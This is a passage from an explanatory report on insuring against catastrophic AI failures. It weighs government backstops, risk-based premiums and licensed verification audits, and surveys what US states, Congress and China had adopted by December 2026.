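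But a guarantee, like the nuclear and terrorism laws, could make companies less careful and crowd out private cover even before anyone claims on it. Leung and colleagues rate moral hazard higher for a government backstop than for any of the other structures. Trout and colleagues call the federal terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking.

The best argument for a government backstop is that developers can already expect a rescue without paying for it. Trout and colleagues argue that committing in advance would at least let the government ask for something in return, such as premiums, security measures or greater transparency.

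A flat charge on every developer would not be enough. Trout criticizes compensation funds such as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which raises most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one.

Premiums that reflected each developer's risk would be fairer, but, like compulsory liability insurance, they might give developers only a weak incentive to reduce that risk. If the $100 billion catastrophe had a 1-in-500 yearly chance, the government's expected cost would be $139 million a year, or about $28 million for each of five developers. A developer that halved its risk would save $14 million a year, far less than a serious safety program is likely to cost.

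Audits and safety conditions could do more. Allen wants governments to license independent verification organizations, which would check AI systems against standards. Fathom, which funded his paper, developed the idea. Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as issuers of securities did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that states would license the verifiers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. A backstop could go further by having the government choose the auditor. The government could also give insurers summaries of its classified model tests, as Trout and colleagues suggest, since no private evaluator could produce them.

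The conditions would have to be enforced before a disaster. A threat to withhold payment afterward from an unsafe developer is hard to believe, because the developer's victims would lose the money. A law could instead fine a developer that failed its audit, or stop it from releasing the model.

### What governments and insurers had adopted by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of any legislature enacting an AI backstop, frontier developers forming a mutual, or anyone issuing an AI catastrophe bond. CSIS found in September that the US government had not taken a position on whether AI insurance should expand or contract.

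Some states have laid part of the groundwork for such insurance. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut authorized a pilot program with up to five verification organizations, starting in July 2027. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would require large frontier developers to hire a verification organization, but according to CSIS, it contains no insurance backstop.

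China has gone further in making AI insurance a national policy. In March 2026 four government agencies issued guidelines to speed up the use of new technology. The guidelines name AI as a priority for specialized insurance and dedicated risk reserves, with pilot programs in three regions. The state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed someone's intellectual property, image or reputation, a very different risk from the failure of a shared model.

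Leung and colleagues expect a public backstop to come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one. Pool Re and the US terrorism program both followed attacks. The nuclear law came before any major accident, but only because utilities would not build reactors without it. AI developers have sold their models without waiting for a similar backstop.
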